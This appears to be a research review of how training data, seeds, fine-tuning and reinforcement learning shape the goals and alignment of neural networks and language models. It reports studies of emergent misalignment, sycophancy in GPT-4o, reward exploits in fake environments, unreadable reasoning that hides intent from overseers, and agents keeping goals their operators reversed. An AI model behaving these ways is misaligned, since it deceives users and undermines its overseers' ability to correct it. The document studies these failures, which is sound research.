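| Fewer than 5 | Stable, but the hierarchical rule applies only to familiar structures |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable |
| 50 or more | Stable, with the hierarchical rule applied generally |

When 99% of the copied sentences were simple, increasing the diversity of the other 1% produced the same pattern, except that the models ended up with the linear rule. Diversity therefore made models commit to a general rule, and the amount of centre embedding determined which one. As in CoinRun, a developer can't count on more varied data to produce the intended behaviour if the variety doesn't favour that behaviour.

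### Starting weights or data order?

Changing the random seed usually changes several things at once. In the colour and shape study, the seed set both the starting weights and the training mazes. An experiment has to hold the starting weights fixed to test whether data order alone can determine the outcome.

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues came close to this in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023). They fine-tuned image networks to judge whether two objects in a picture were the same, then tested them on unfamiliar kinds of object. The networks always started from the same weights, pretrained with CLIP, a method that trains on pictures with captions. They state that the only randomness was in how the data were divided into batches, which implies that the new output layer they added also started with the same weights each time.

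In two configurations, the runs fell into two distinct groups on all three unfamiliar datasets. One of five runs of a transformer trained on squiggles did much worse than the rest, as did two of five runs of a convolutional network trained on handwritten characters. No other configuration showed such a gap on all three datasets. Batching alone can therefore determine how a network generalises, but five runs give only a rough idea of how often this happens. One failure in five is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 72%.

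Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, varied the two sources of randomness separately. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, correctly nested, or had unequal numbers, so a model could succeed by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The test strings had equal numbers but incorrect nesting, so the two rules gave opposite answers.

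For each of 18 combinations of settings, Li and colleagues trained models with five sets of starting weights and three data orders. Changing only the starting weights had about as large an effect as changing only the data order. In the most extreme cases, either change shifted accuracy on the test strings by more than 90 percentage points. The settings also had a large effect. One-layer models never learned to check nesting, while two-layer models tended to. Weight decay made one- and three-layer models more likely to count brackets and two-layer models more likely to check nesting.

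Weight decay also affected computations left over from early training. Without it, 18 of 30 one-layer models judged the unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone, while none of the one-layer models trained with it did. The 18 models can't have used this rule on ordinary strings, where it fails on half of the incorrect examples. Li and colleagues think the rule comes from a circuit that the models needed early in training and later learned to suppress, but only on familiar inputs. This small case supports the idea that unused computations can survive gradient training and still affect behaviour under distribution shift, and that weight decay can remove them.

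The effects of starting weights and data order can also interact. Suppose starting weights A generalise well with data order 1 and badly with order 2, while weights B do the reverse. Changing either the weights or the order then changes the result, even though neither set of weights and neither order is better on average. Yang and Park (2026) found a similar interaction in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They trained small transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, then fine-tuned them to calculate angles. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test combined the two groups.

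Across 278 pretraining seeds, the final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Yang and Park then combined ten sets of starting weights with ten data orders. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights would do with a different data order, or how well its data order would do with different starting weights. *The FID Lottery* (2026) found a similar interaction in the quality of generated images, and warns that varying one source of randomness at a time understates the full effect of the seed.

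Yang and Park also tried to transfer the advantage of a good seed to two bad ones. Training the bad models to imitate the good model's outputs made them agree with it more often but did not improve their generalisation after fine-tuning. Training them to imitate its internal activations raised their accuracy on the mixed test to 27% and 28%. Models that behave alike can therefore respond differently to further training, as the two-weight network did when its weights were unbalanced.

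These experiments provide little evidence about the implicit regulariser, because they measure how much individual runs differ, not how the average run drifts. None of them varied the batch size. They do confirm that comparing seeds can hide a difference in what the models learned, which was a weakness of the golden-path experiments.

### Training on the worst case

If the data that separate two goals are rare, a developer can try to make training concentrate on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether this works in practice. Their theorem about proxies assumes a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, in which distinguishing levels are more common in deployment than in training. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy optimal for the proxy goal earns a true reward more than $C$ below the best possible. In the other levels, every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for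 the true goal.

Their alternative objective, in which an adversary chooses the levels, minimises the worst-case *regret*. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is its shortfall from the best possible reward there:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

A mouse that loses the full reward of 1 in one out of every thousand mazes has an average regret of 0.001, but its worst-case regret is 1.

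Their guarantee for this objective has a short proof. A policy that can observe the whole level can in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, whatever the mix of levels. The result doesn't require knowing the proxy goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary training in three grid worlds. The first is the maze where the cheese is usually in a corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is "go to the dish". In the third, a mouse collects keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns reward. The usual training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible, but the test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting them all wastes time.

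With ordinary training, agents in the corner and key worlds pursued the wrong goal until levels that distinguished it from the intended goal made up about 10% of the training data. About 1% was enough in the dish world, and no more than 2% was needed in CoinRun. No single fraction is safe for every task, and the fractions differed even between simple games with similar networks and training algorithms.

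The regret-based methods usually did better. The simpler one stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them again, and the more advanced one also makes random edits to those levels. With 1% distinguishing levels in the corner world, all of the regret-based methods produced agents that sought the cheese, while ordinary training did not. The best combination, the editing method with exact regret values, was robust in all three worlds at every non-zero fraction of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

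However, a method can't replay a level it has never generated, so when the training data contained no distinguishing levels, the editing method worked only if its edits could create them. The more practical versions also had to estimate regret from the agent's best score so far in each level. In the distinguishing levels of the key world, the agent rarely scored high by chance, so the estimates were too low and the adversary often chose the wrong levels. The editing method then did worse than ordinary training.

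The exact regret values came from a program that could calculate the best possible score in each maze, and no comparable program exists for most tasks people give language models. Toy experiments also start with a short list of candidate goals and levels designed to distinguish between them. Even then, the first test of colour against shape missed the colour channels. A language model could have learned far more goals than anyone has thought to test.

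## Experiments on language models

Experiments on language models mostly measure behaviour rather than test for particular goals. Researchers test whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers truthfully or accepts correction, then change something and test it again. A change in these scores does not necessarily mean that the model's goal has changed, because the model may have kept its goal but lost a skill or habit it needs to act on it. The experiments differ mainly in whether they change the model's weights or only the text in its context.

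### Further training on ordinary tasks

Companies often fine-tune a finished chatbot for a narrower job. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, measured the side effects on four alignment-trained chat models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on maths or programming problems, using either supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions or reinforcement learning (GRPO) that rewarded correct ones. They then scored the models on 15 aspects of alignment, including refusals, truthfulness, stereotyping and stated preferences about power and shutdown.

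Supervised fine-tuning moved the scores by 4.96 percentage points on average, and reinforcement learning by 1.53. A statistical test with a five-point margin found clear shifts in 18 of the 60 combinations of model and measure after supervised fine-tuning, but in only three after reinforcement learning. The changes after supervised fine-tuning ranged from a loss of 26 points to a gain of 18, and gains were nearly as common as losses. The sizes of the shifts are more informative than their directions, because some of the directions are hard to interpret. For example, Elcock and colleagues define corrigibility as accepting correction from authorised operators, yet they score a lower rate of accepting modification as better.

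The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The supervised runs took more steps than the reinforcement learning runs, and their learning rate was four times as high in maths and twice as high in programming. If their schedule decayed to zero, their learning rate summed over all steps was about five times as large as for reinforcement learning in maths and about twice as large in programming. Adam-type optimisers move each weight by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate, so this difference alone could have moved the supervised models' weights further from the original model's. Elcock and colleagues also trained only one seed per setting.

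Reinforcement learning had a further advantage in the form of a small penalty for moving away from the original model. To see what such a penalty does, they added one to supervised fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{supervised}}+\beta\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{original}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

In the two models tested, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.5 cut the average shift from 4.68 to 2.29 points, while $\beta=0.05$ had little effect. The penalty preserves whatever the original model did, so it also reversed some of the improvements.

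Some scores, such as agreement with users' opinions, moved away from their starting values early in training and then partly recovered, while the models' internal activations kept moving further from where they started. In tests for persistence, a score that returns to its old value is therefore weak evidence that the model has returned to its old state.

### Values taught during pretraining

Developers normally teach a model how to behave only after pretraining. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested whether values last longer if training includes them from the start. They had another model write short first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents, judging the content against a written constitution. One version of their 3-billion-parameter model was trained on these comments throughout pretraining, a second only in the final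 stage, and a control not at all. All versions then had the same chat training.

The early version chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than the late version, although neither had been trained on such dilemmas. In a smaller model with less pretraining, the gap was about 4 points. The early version also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the late and control versions ranked learning and creativity highest. Late exposure worked at least as well as early exposure for resisting *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to make a model comply with harmful requests.

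This comparison is useful because the early and late versions learned from the same tokens in a different order. The training objective, averaged over the data, is nearly the same for both, so it can't explain why they behave differently. The experiment resembles those on data order in small models in this respect, but here the order was chosen deliberately rather than set by a random seed.

The advantage in the dilemmas appeared only if the chat training used answers written in the same voice as the comments, which connected the assistant to what the model had learned in pretraining. Minder and colleagues also removed every example that cited a particular article of the constitution from the chat data. The early model still cited the missing articles at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the control model never cited them. Some of what the early model learned in pretraining had therefore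 survived chat training that didn't repeat it.

They then trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. The success rate of jailbreaks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the version, and early training gave no clear protection. All versions also did worse on the constitution and the dilemmas, but those with early training still did better than the others. This shows that the effect of early training lasted, but it does not show that the values stayed as strong as before. These tests also compare the probabilities a model gives to listed options, and do not directly measure what it would do as an agent.

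### Replay

The loss of old abilities during new training is called *catastrophic forgetting*, and the most direct remedy is *replay*, which mixes examples from earlier training into the new data. *Beyond Static Models* notes that developers must either store the old examples, which may raise privacy problems, or generate substitutes. When Minder and colleagues added 3,000 safety examples from the chat training to the chemistry data, the jailbreak success rate ended at about 2% in every version, and the scores on values also recovered.

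Replay changes the training objective, which becomes

$$\hat R=\tfrac{60}{63}\,\hat R_{\text{chemistry}}+\tfrac{3}{63}\,\hat R_{\text{safety}}$$

if every example counts equally. Safety examples have a weight of less than 5%. In the worked example with the quadratic feature, a model that could fit every point reached the same fit for any positive weights. The success of such a small share suggests something similar here: the model had room for both chemistry and refusals, but the chemistry data alone put no constraint on refusals. Since both use many of the same weights, updates made for chemistry changed the refusals as well.

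The replayed examples and the jailbreak test both involve harmful requests, so we can't tell from the result how well replay would protect a disposition that the stored examples don't cover. The experiment also mixed the old examples into the new training from the first step, so it shows that replay can prevent the loss, but not whether it can reverse it afterwards.

### Which examples do the damage?

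Replay requires a stock of safety examples. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked whether leaving out certain new examples could work instead. They measured the size of the gradient that each of 15,000 harmless instructions with answers produced in the original model. They then fine-tuned copies of two models on the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, 3,000 with gradients near the median, or 3,000 chosen at random.

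They measured safety by the attack success rate and by a *safety margin*. To calculate the margin, they perturbed the model's weights in 100 random directions and averaged how far the attack success rate stayed below 100%. A model with a large margin stays safe even if its weights change somewhat.

| Examples used | Safety margin kept (Qwen, Llama) | Successful attacks (Qwen, Llama) |
|---|---|---|
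| None | 100%, 100% | 2.1%, 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 62%, 72% | 18.4%, 15.1% |
| Random | 73%, 78% | 12.7%, 9.8% |
| Near the median | 83%, 88% | 5.8%, 4.9% |

The examples with the largest gradients were mostly short-answer tasks, such as classification, where an aligned model would write a long answer but the target was a few words. None had harmful content. Training on them also left the models' outputs closer to those of their pretrained versions, measured by divergence, than training on the median examples did. Bach and colleagues take this as support for the idea that alignment is a small adjustment to a much larger body of training, and that some updates undo that adjustment.

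In a longer test with three seeds, they trained models on four tasks in succession: general instructions, arithmetic, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, ordinary fine-tuning of the Qwen model gave an attack success rate of 36.7%, compared with 10.2% when they selected examples near the median in each batch. Selecting the same share at random gave 31.1%, so using fewer examples explains little of the improvement. Selecting the examples with the smallest gradients was safer still, but lowered performance on the tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

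Gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a set size, left attack success at 31.2%. Bach and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the particular examples and not just in the size of their gradients. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because clipping normally applies to the average gradient of a whole batch, and the AdamW optimiser they used rescales its steps anyway. An example with a large gradient can therefore still dominate the direction of the average after clipping. The experiment also doesn't separate these examples' effect through the ordinary loss from their effect through the implicit regulariser, since removing them weakens both.

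### Reinforcement learning and language drift

If reinforcement learning barely moves alignment scores, it may seem surprising that it can move a model further than supervised training does in another respect. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, published in October, studied *language drift*, in which the reasoning that a model writes before its answer becomes odd or unreadable. They define its size as

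$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $P_{\text{human}}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for the prompt $x$.

They prove that reinforcement learning places no upper limit on this drift if it rewards only the final answer. Write $z$ for the reasoning and $y$ for the answer. The expected reward depends on

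$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_z\pi(y\mid x,z)\,\pi(z\mid x),$$

so a model can replace readable reasoning with private shorthand and earn the same reward, provided the shorthand leads to the same answers. Supervised training does limit the drift, because its loss covers the reasoning as well. As with GPT-3's behaviour on prompts outside its dataset, the objective leaves open whatever it doesn't score.

Another of their theorems is that any limit on language drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. The theorem doesn't establish their inference that readable reasoning and top performance may be incompatible. If people give the wrong answer to a sum 10% of the time, a model that gives it with probability one in a million has a drift of about 1.06, and one that gives it with probability one in a trillion has a drift of about 2.44, even if both write clear reasoning. Under this definition, drift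 grows without limit as a model becomes certain of the right answer. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a change in the answers alone can satisfy the theorem, but they argue that on tasks people find hard, correct answers would have to follow from reasoning with a changed meaning.

The experiments used three small pretrained models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, a set of school maths problems, and five seeds for each model and method. To measure readability, the researchers gave three other models part of a model's reasoning, without the original question, and had them guess the answer it would reach. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, even among versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

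They attribute this to how new the task was to each model. The original Qwen model already solved about 61% of the problems, counting those where it answered correctly and then went on to invent another question. Much of its improvement to 79% therefore came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma started at 8% and 3%, so they had more to discover during training. The explanation is plausible, but Qwen was the only model already familiar with the task, so some other feature of it could be responsible.

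Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning with different seeds were also worse at following one another's reasoning than supervised models were. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. Part of the difference could have simpler causes. Supervised runs all imitate the same written solutions, and the reasoning learned by reinforcement may be hard for any reader to follow, including models from other runs.

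The apparent clash with Elcock and colleagues disappears once we compare what each study measured.

| | Elcock and colleagues | Sullivan and Koller |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Chat models with alignment training | Pretrained models without it |
| Task | Maths or programming | School maths, new to two of the three models |
| Outcome | Answers to alignment tests | How well other models follow the reasoning |
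| Seeds per setting | One | Five |

A model could keep refusing harmful requests while its reasoning became unreadable, so both findings can be true of the same model. Developers often read a model's reasoning to find out what it is trying to do, so language drift makes a change in values harder to detect, though it is not evidence of one. The alignment scores do not show that reinforcement learning is safe in general, because the rewards in that study were for correct maths and working code. A reward that a model can earn by deceiving people would directly reinforce deception.

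### Emergent misalignment

The experiments described so far used harmless new training data. In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples also behaves badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident when they fine-tuned a chat model to write insecure code and it began to endorse AI dominance and extremist politics when answering questions unrelated to code. Later experiments produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other narrow datasets.

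*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) first examines how thoroughly a model learns its narrow dataset. In most of the experiments, broad misalignment rose as the training loss fell. One dataset may therefore appear more corrupting than another simply because the model has learned it better.

They also tested whether a different training path could fit the bad examples equally well while doing less harm elsewhere. They trained one 32-billion-weight model on one dataset of risky financial advice and varied the *learning schedule*, which sets how the learning rate changes during training. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, some restarted it partway, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. They then looked for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower training loss also had the better alignment score, and recorded the largest gap.

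The largest gap between two runs was about 17 points out of 100 with only 24 test questions, but never much above 4 with 200 or more. The larger figure seems to have been mostly noise, which is a risk whenever researchers pick the most extreme pair from many runs. On the largest set of harmful questions, the correlation between training loss and alignment score was about 0.75 to 0.84, so how well a run had learned the bad advice mattered much more than its schedule.

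### Similarity to the training data

Emergent misalignment does not spread evenly. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that they could partly predict, before training began, where it would appear. They recorded a model's internal activations on the training examples and on 822 ordinary prompts, chosen because each could plausibly receive a harmful answer. They then measured how far each prompt's activations were from the centre of the training examples' activations.

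After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the centre drew more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance from the centre and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. Li and colleagues chose the network layer with the strongest correlation for each combination, which somewhat exaggerates the average, but the relation held across many layers.

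Distance seems to reflect the form of a request as well as its subject. To test this, the researchers rewrote datasets without changing their content, for example by turning bad medical advice into a programming function that returned the same advice. Changing the format cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average, and examples written as advice spread more misalignment than examples written as code. But the test questions resembled requests for advice, so testing with programming tasks might have given a different ranking.

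Li and colleagues found evidence against the popular idea that every narrow dataset brings out the same evil character in a model. For each fine-tuned model, they calculated the direction in activation space that separated misaligned from aligned answers. In one model family, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular. When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, the model became more misaligned. A developer who tests a correction on one kind of bad data therefore can't assume it will work for another.

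Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, reached a related conclusion by separating the topic of a prompt from its task. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), and fine-tuned a model on bad answers from each of the 12 combinations. Misalignment spread easily to other topics but less easily to other tasks. A model trained to give bad medical advice was likely to give bad financial advice too, but less likely to write a misleading summary of a medical text.

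Reversing the effect depended much less on the choice of combination. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on good answers from almost any of the 12 combinations brought its rate of misaligned answers close to zero, whatever had caused the misalignment. Unlike in the replay experiment, the correction came after the model had become misaligned. It may have built on what remained of the original models' safety training, as Askin and colleagues suggest for a similar result. A misaligned model can still do harm before it is corrected, and the experiment doesn't show that the corrected model would resist further fine-tuning on bad examples.

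### What pretraining contributes

Zhang and colleagues found signs that pretraining influences which questions a misaligned model answers harmfully. Questions that got more harmful answers from the pretrained model also tended to get more from the misaligned model, with an average correlation of about 0.3. They could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning from the activations on each question before fine-tuning. The rest presumably depends on the fine-tuning data and on features of the model that their method missed.

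Askin and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-sized model on an artificial language so that they could change the pretraining data directly. Each task had two valid kinds of answer, and they labelled one aligned and the other misaligned. After pretraining on a mixture of the two, the model learned to give only aligned answers in every setting. They then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers in one setting and measured how far such answers spread to other settings.

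On the easiest task, the spread was between 15% and 18%, whether misaligned answers made up 32.5% of the pretraining data or all of it. On the hardest task, it rose from about 7% to 15% over the same range. The misaligned answers were harmless alternatives, such as giving the first step of a sequence instead of the last, so the results are evidence about how learned habits spread, not about harmful intent. They suggest that alignment training can hide the effects of a difference in pretraining, which reappear when the model is trained further.

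Training on harmless-looking text can also make a model misaligned. In *subliminal learning*, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model through data that don't mention the trait. Askin and colleagues had students write their own answers to ordinary prompts, while a misaligned teacher only provided the probability that it would have chosen each token. In one model family, teachers that gave misaligned answers 83% of the time produced students that did so 67% of the time, compared with 7% for the original model. Students trained on maths problems still gave misaligned answers about 25% of the time. Inspecting the text is therefore not enough when the training signal comes from another model, because the teacher's probabilities are also part of the training objective.

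### Data or optimiser noise?

The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that the data is the main influence. Rewriting the same bad advice as code roughly halved its effect, while changing the learning schedule changed the results by a few points. Changing the schedule also changes the strength of the implicit regulariser during training, because the regulariser's coefficient is proportional to the learning rate. If the regulariser strongly favoured one way of generalising from bad advice, some of the schedules should have produced more clearly different results.

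This is only indirect evidence about minibatch noise, since none of these studies is a controlled test of it. Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the batch size in the schedule experiment, and all the runs began from the same chat model. They also trained only small added matrices and left the original weights frozen, which restricts the directions any drift could take. Elcock and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning data for three to ten epochs, and the regulariser should matter most under such repetition, but they didn't vary the batch size either.

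The order of the training data also matters. In the pretraining experiment, the same comments had different effects early and late in training, so a developer who knows only the proportions in a dataset can't predict the resulting values. The grammar experiments showed that data can have a large effect on average while the seed still has a large effect on a single run. To measure both effects, researchers would have to repeat each fine-tuning run with many seeds, which few of these studies did.

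### The same weights with and without reasoning

Before attributing a change in scores to training, an experimenter needs to know how much the scores vary when the model hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) begins with a *null test*, which compares two samples of answers from the same model and should find no difference. Kaplan then fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varying the harmful share from none to all of it. The test questions covered self-interest, acceptance of oversight and harmful requests.

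The behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't reason before answering, got steadily worse as the share of harmful training data increased. Qwen3.5-9B, which does reason first, gave the same answers as a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share was above three quarters, and the change became visible only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, Qwen's behaviour also got steadily worse as the harmful share increased, consistent with measurements of its internal activations.

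The model's written reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, which suggests that it was not hiding bad intentions. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text still seemed to mask about half as much of the change as the reasoning did, so some of the effect must come from having any text between the question and the answer. This matters in practice because operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money. A model can pass a safety test at one reasoning setting and fail it at another with the same weights, so any claim that a disposition has persisted needs to specify the setting.

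### Goal drift in a growing context

Text in the context can also change an agent's conduct over a long task. *Goal drift* is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. In Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), *Inherited Goal Drift*, the agent manages a simulated investment fund. Its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before the conversation, tells it to maximise profit. Messages from stakeholders then press it to invest in companies with low emissions, which in this simulation always means giving up profit. The drift score at time $t$ is

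$$GD_t=0.5-0.5\left(\frac{\text{money in line with the goal}-\text{money against it}}{\text{total budget}}\right).$$

An agent with 80% of its money in profitable companies and 20% in green ones scores 0.2. The score can return to zero if the agent sells the wrong shares.

Menon and colleagues tested eight models and variants released in 2024 and 2025, with ten seeds for each experiment in the trading simulation. The oldest, GPT-4o-mini, drifted under pressure. All the others showed no drift or almost none over 30 steps. The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them manage the fund for ten more steps. Several continued in the wrong direction.

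The two tests together distinguish agents that follow the system prompt from agents that carry on as before. Both kinds of agent make the same trades while their own records are consistent with their goals. Giving them an inherited record of bad trades separates the two, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun. Near-zero drift in the first test was therefore no evidence that an agent was following its instructions rather than its history.

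Two further tests made the system prompt conflict with other text. In one, the experimenters reversed the goal in the system prompt after the agent itself had traded for 15 steps. In the other, a user message at the start directly contradicted the system prompt.

| Model | Takes over the drifted run | Goal in system prompt reversed | User contradicts system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini | Returns to the goal | Switches | Follows the system prompt in every run |
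| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Identifies the goal but falls short | Switches | Mostly follows the user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without | Drifts further | Switches | Mostly follows the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Identifies the goal but falls short | Switches | Follows the system prompt more often than without reasoning |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifts further | Keeps the old goal | Second only to the GPT models |

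Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning also kept the old goal after the reversal. Persistence is a fault here, since the agent keeps pursuing something its operator no longer wants. Obeying the system prompt in a direct conflict also did not predict resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B obeyed it fairly well but resisted drift badly.

Some of the measured drift may reflect poor execution or unclear instructions instead of a different goal. In another experiment, agents had to reduce emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. When they took over from GPT-4o-mini ten steps after the switch was due, most identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the green shares they already held. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. In the earlier takeover test, GPT-5-mini drifted noticeably at first, but followed the goal perfectly once the experimenters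 stated in its prompt that it must use the whole budget, including money already in shares.

The results also varied with the task. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation, in which an agent orders the queue in an emergency room, and ran each experiment with five seeds. They measured drift as the number of pairs of patients in the wrong order divided by the number of possible wrong pairs. Most models recovered fully after inheriting a wrongly ordered queue, and only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after taking over from an agent that had drifted under pressure. The simpler task may have made the right action easier to find.

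The emergency room experiment also shows a limit of the measure. The agent was told to put insured patients first and then pressured to treat the most severely ill first instead, so it could score badly because it cared about saving lives. These experiments measure drift as departure from an instruction. To test whether an agent's learned goal had persisted, experimenters would need to know what that goal was before the pressure began.

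## Observations from deployed systems and large training runs

Companies that run large models have published a few accounts of a model changing in ways they didn't intend. These cases involve real users and full-sized systems, which small experiments can't reproduce. But a company usually changes several things in one update, and it seldom publishes results from a copy trained without the suspect change. This makes it easier to show that behaviour shifted than to show why, or whether a goal shifted too.

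### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mixture of reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model uses memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary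 reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably made sycophancy worse because it can favour agreeable answers.

Changes can pass separate tests and fail in combination. Suppose, hypothetically, that the primary signal favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 0.3 points, and that two changes each shift the scores by 0.2 in favour of the flattering answer. The candid answer still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 and training makes it more common.

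OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem partly because none of them measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. The company also tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials count thumbs-up clicks among their measures, so this one had some of the same bias as the new reward. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the numbers were good. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first account, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records a reaction to one answer, so it can't register harm that appears weeks later.

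Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change helped without altering the weights, so the sycophancy must have depended partly on the model's instructions. The rollback replaced the weights, so it provides no evidence about whether further training would have removed the tendency.

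The change in behaviour is well established, but its cause is inferred. To test that inference, OpenAI would have to train versions that each leave out one part of the update and compare them with the full version. Even that would not identify the learned goal, because a model with the goal of gaining approval and a model with a habit of agreeing would behave alike in most conversations. They might behave differently with a user who promises a thumbs-up for harsh criticism. The developers had also changed the training objective, so this was not a case of a learned goal drifting under a fixed objective.

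### Live retraining at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains some of its models on users' reactions many times a day. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to offer nothing.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion has an expected reward of

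$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25.$$

A model that maximises this reward makes a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and the possibility of moving to other places in the code. Another option was to leave the model unchanged and train a separate filter to hide weak suggestions, as GitHub did for Copilot in 2022.

The gradient estimate is unbiased only if the current model produced the suggestions in the data. Cursor therefore has to release each new version and collect data from it before the next update, which takes one and a half to two hours. The model handles over 400 million requests a day.

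The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions than before, assuming the same number of requests, but rejected far fewer. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, this would roughly double the average reward per request. The objective seems to have worked as its designers intended. But acceptance is only a proxy for good code, and testing whether the code improved would require checking whether accepted suggestions contained more or fewer bugs than before.

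In *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) describe Tab's reward as covering a single step. They think the model probably affects its own later inputs, though not prominently. For example, a programmer who accepts one suggestion then writes the next lines to fit it. Tab's updates don't account for this effect, just as ordinary retraining doesn't account for a model's influence on its data.

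### Reward exploits in Composer

In 2026, Cursor applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Developers usually train such agents on simulated tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) that a simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer well, but not the programmer's behaviour. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in an interview, Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, that the model can sometimes recognise a fake environment and then tries tricks to raise its reward there. He gives no measurements, but he describes a distribution shift that the model can detect.

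In the live method, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model, turns the users' responses into rewards and updates all the weights. It then runs its standard tests and releases the new version if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. In trials with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. A comparison with the same amount of extra training on simulated tasks would be needed to show how much of this improvement came from live feedback.

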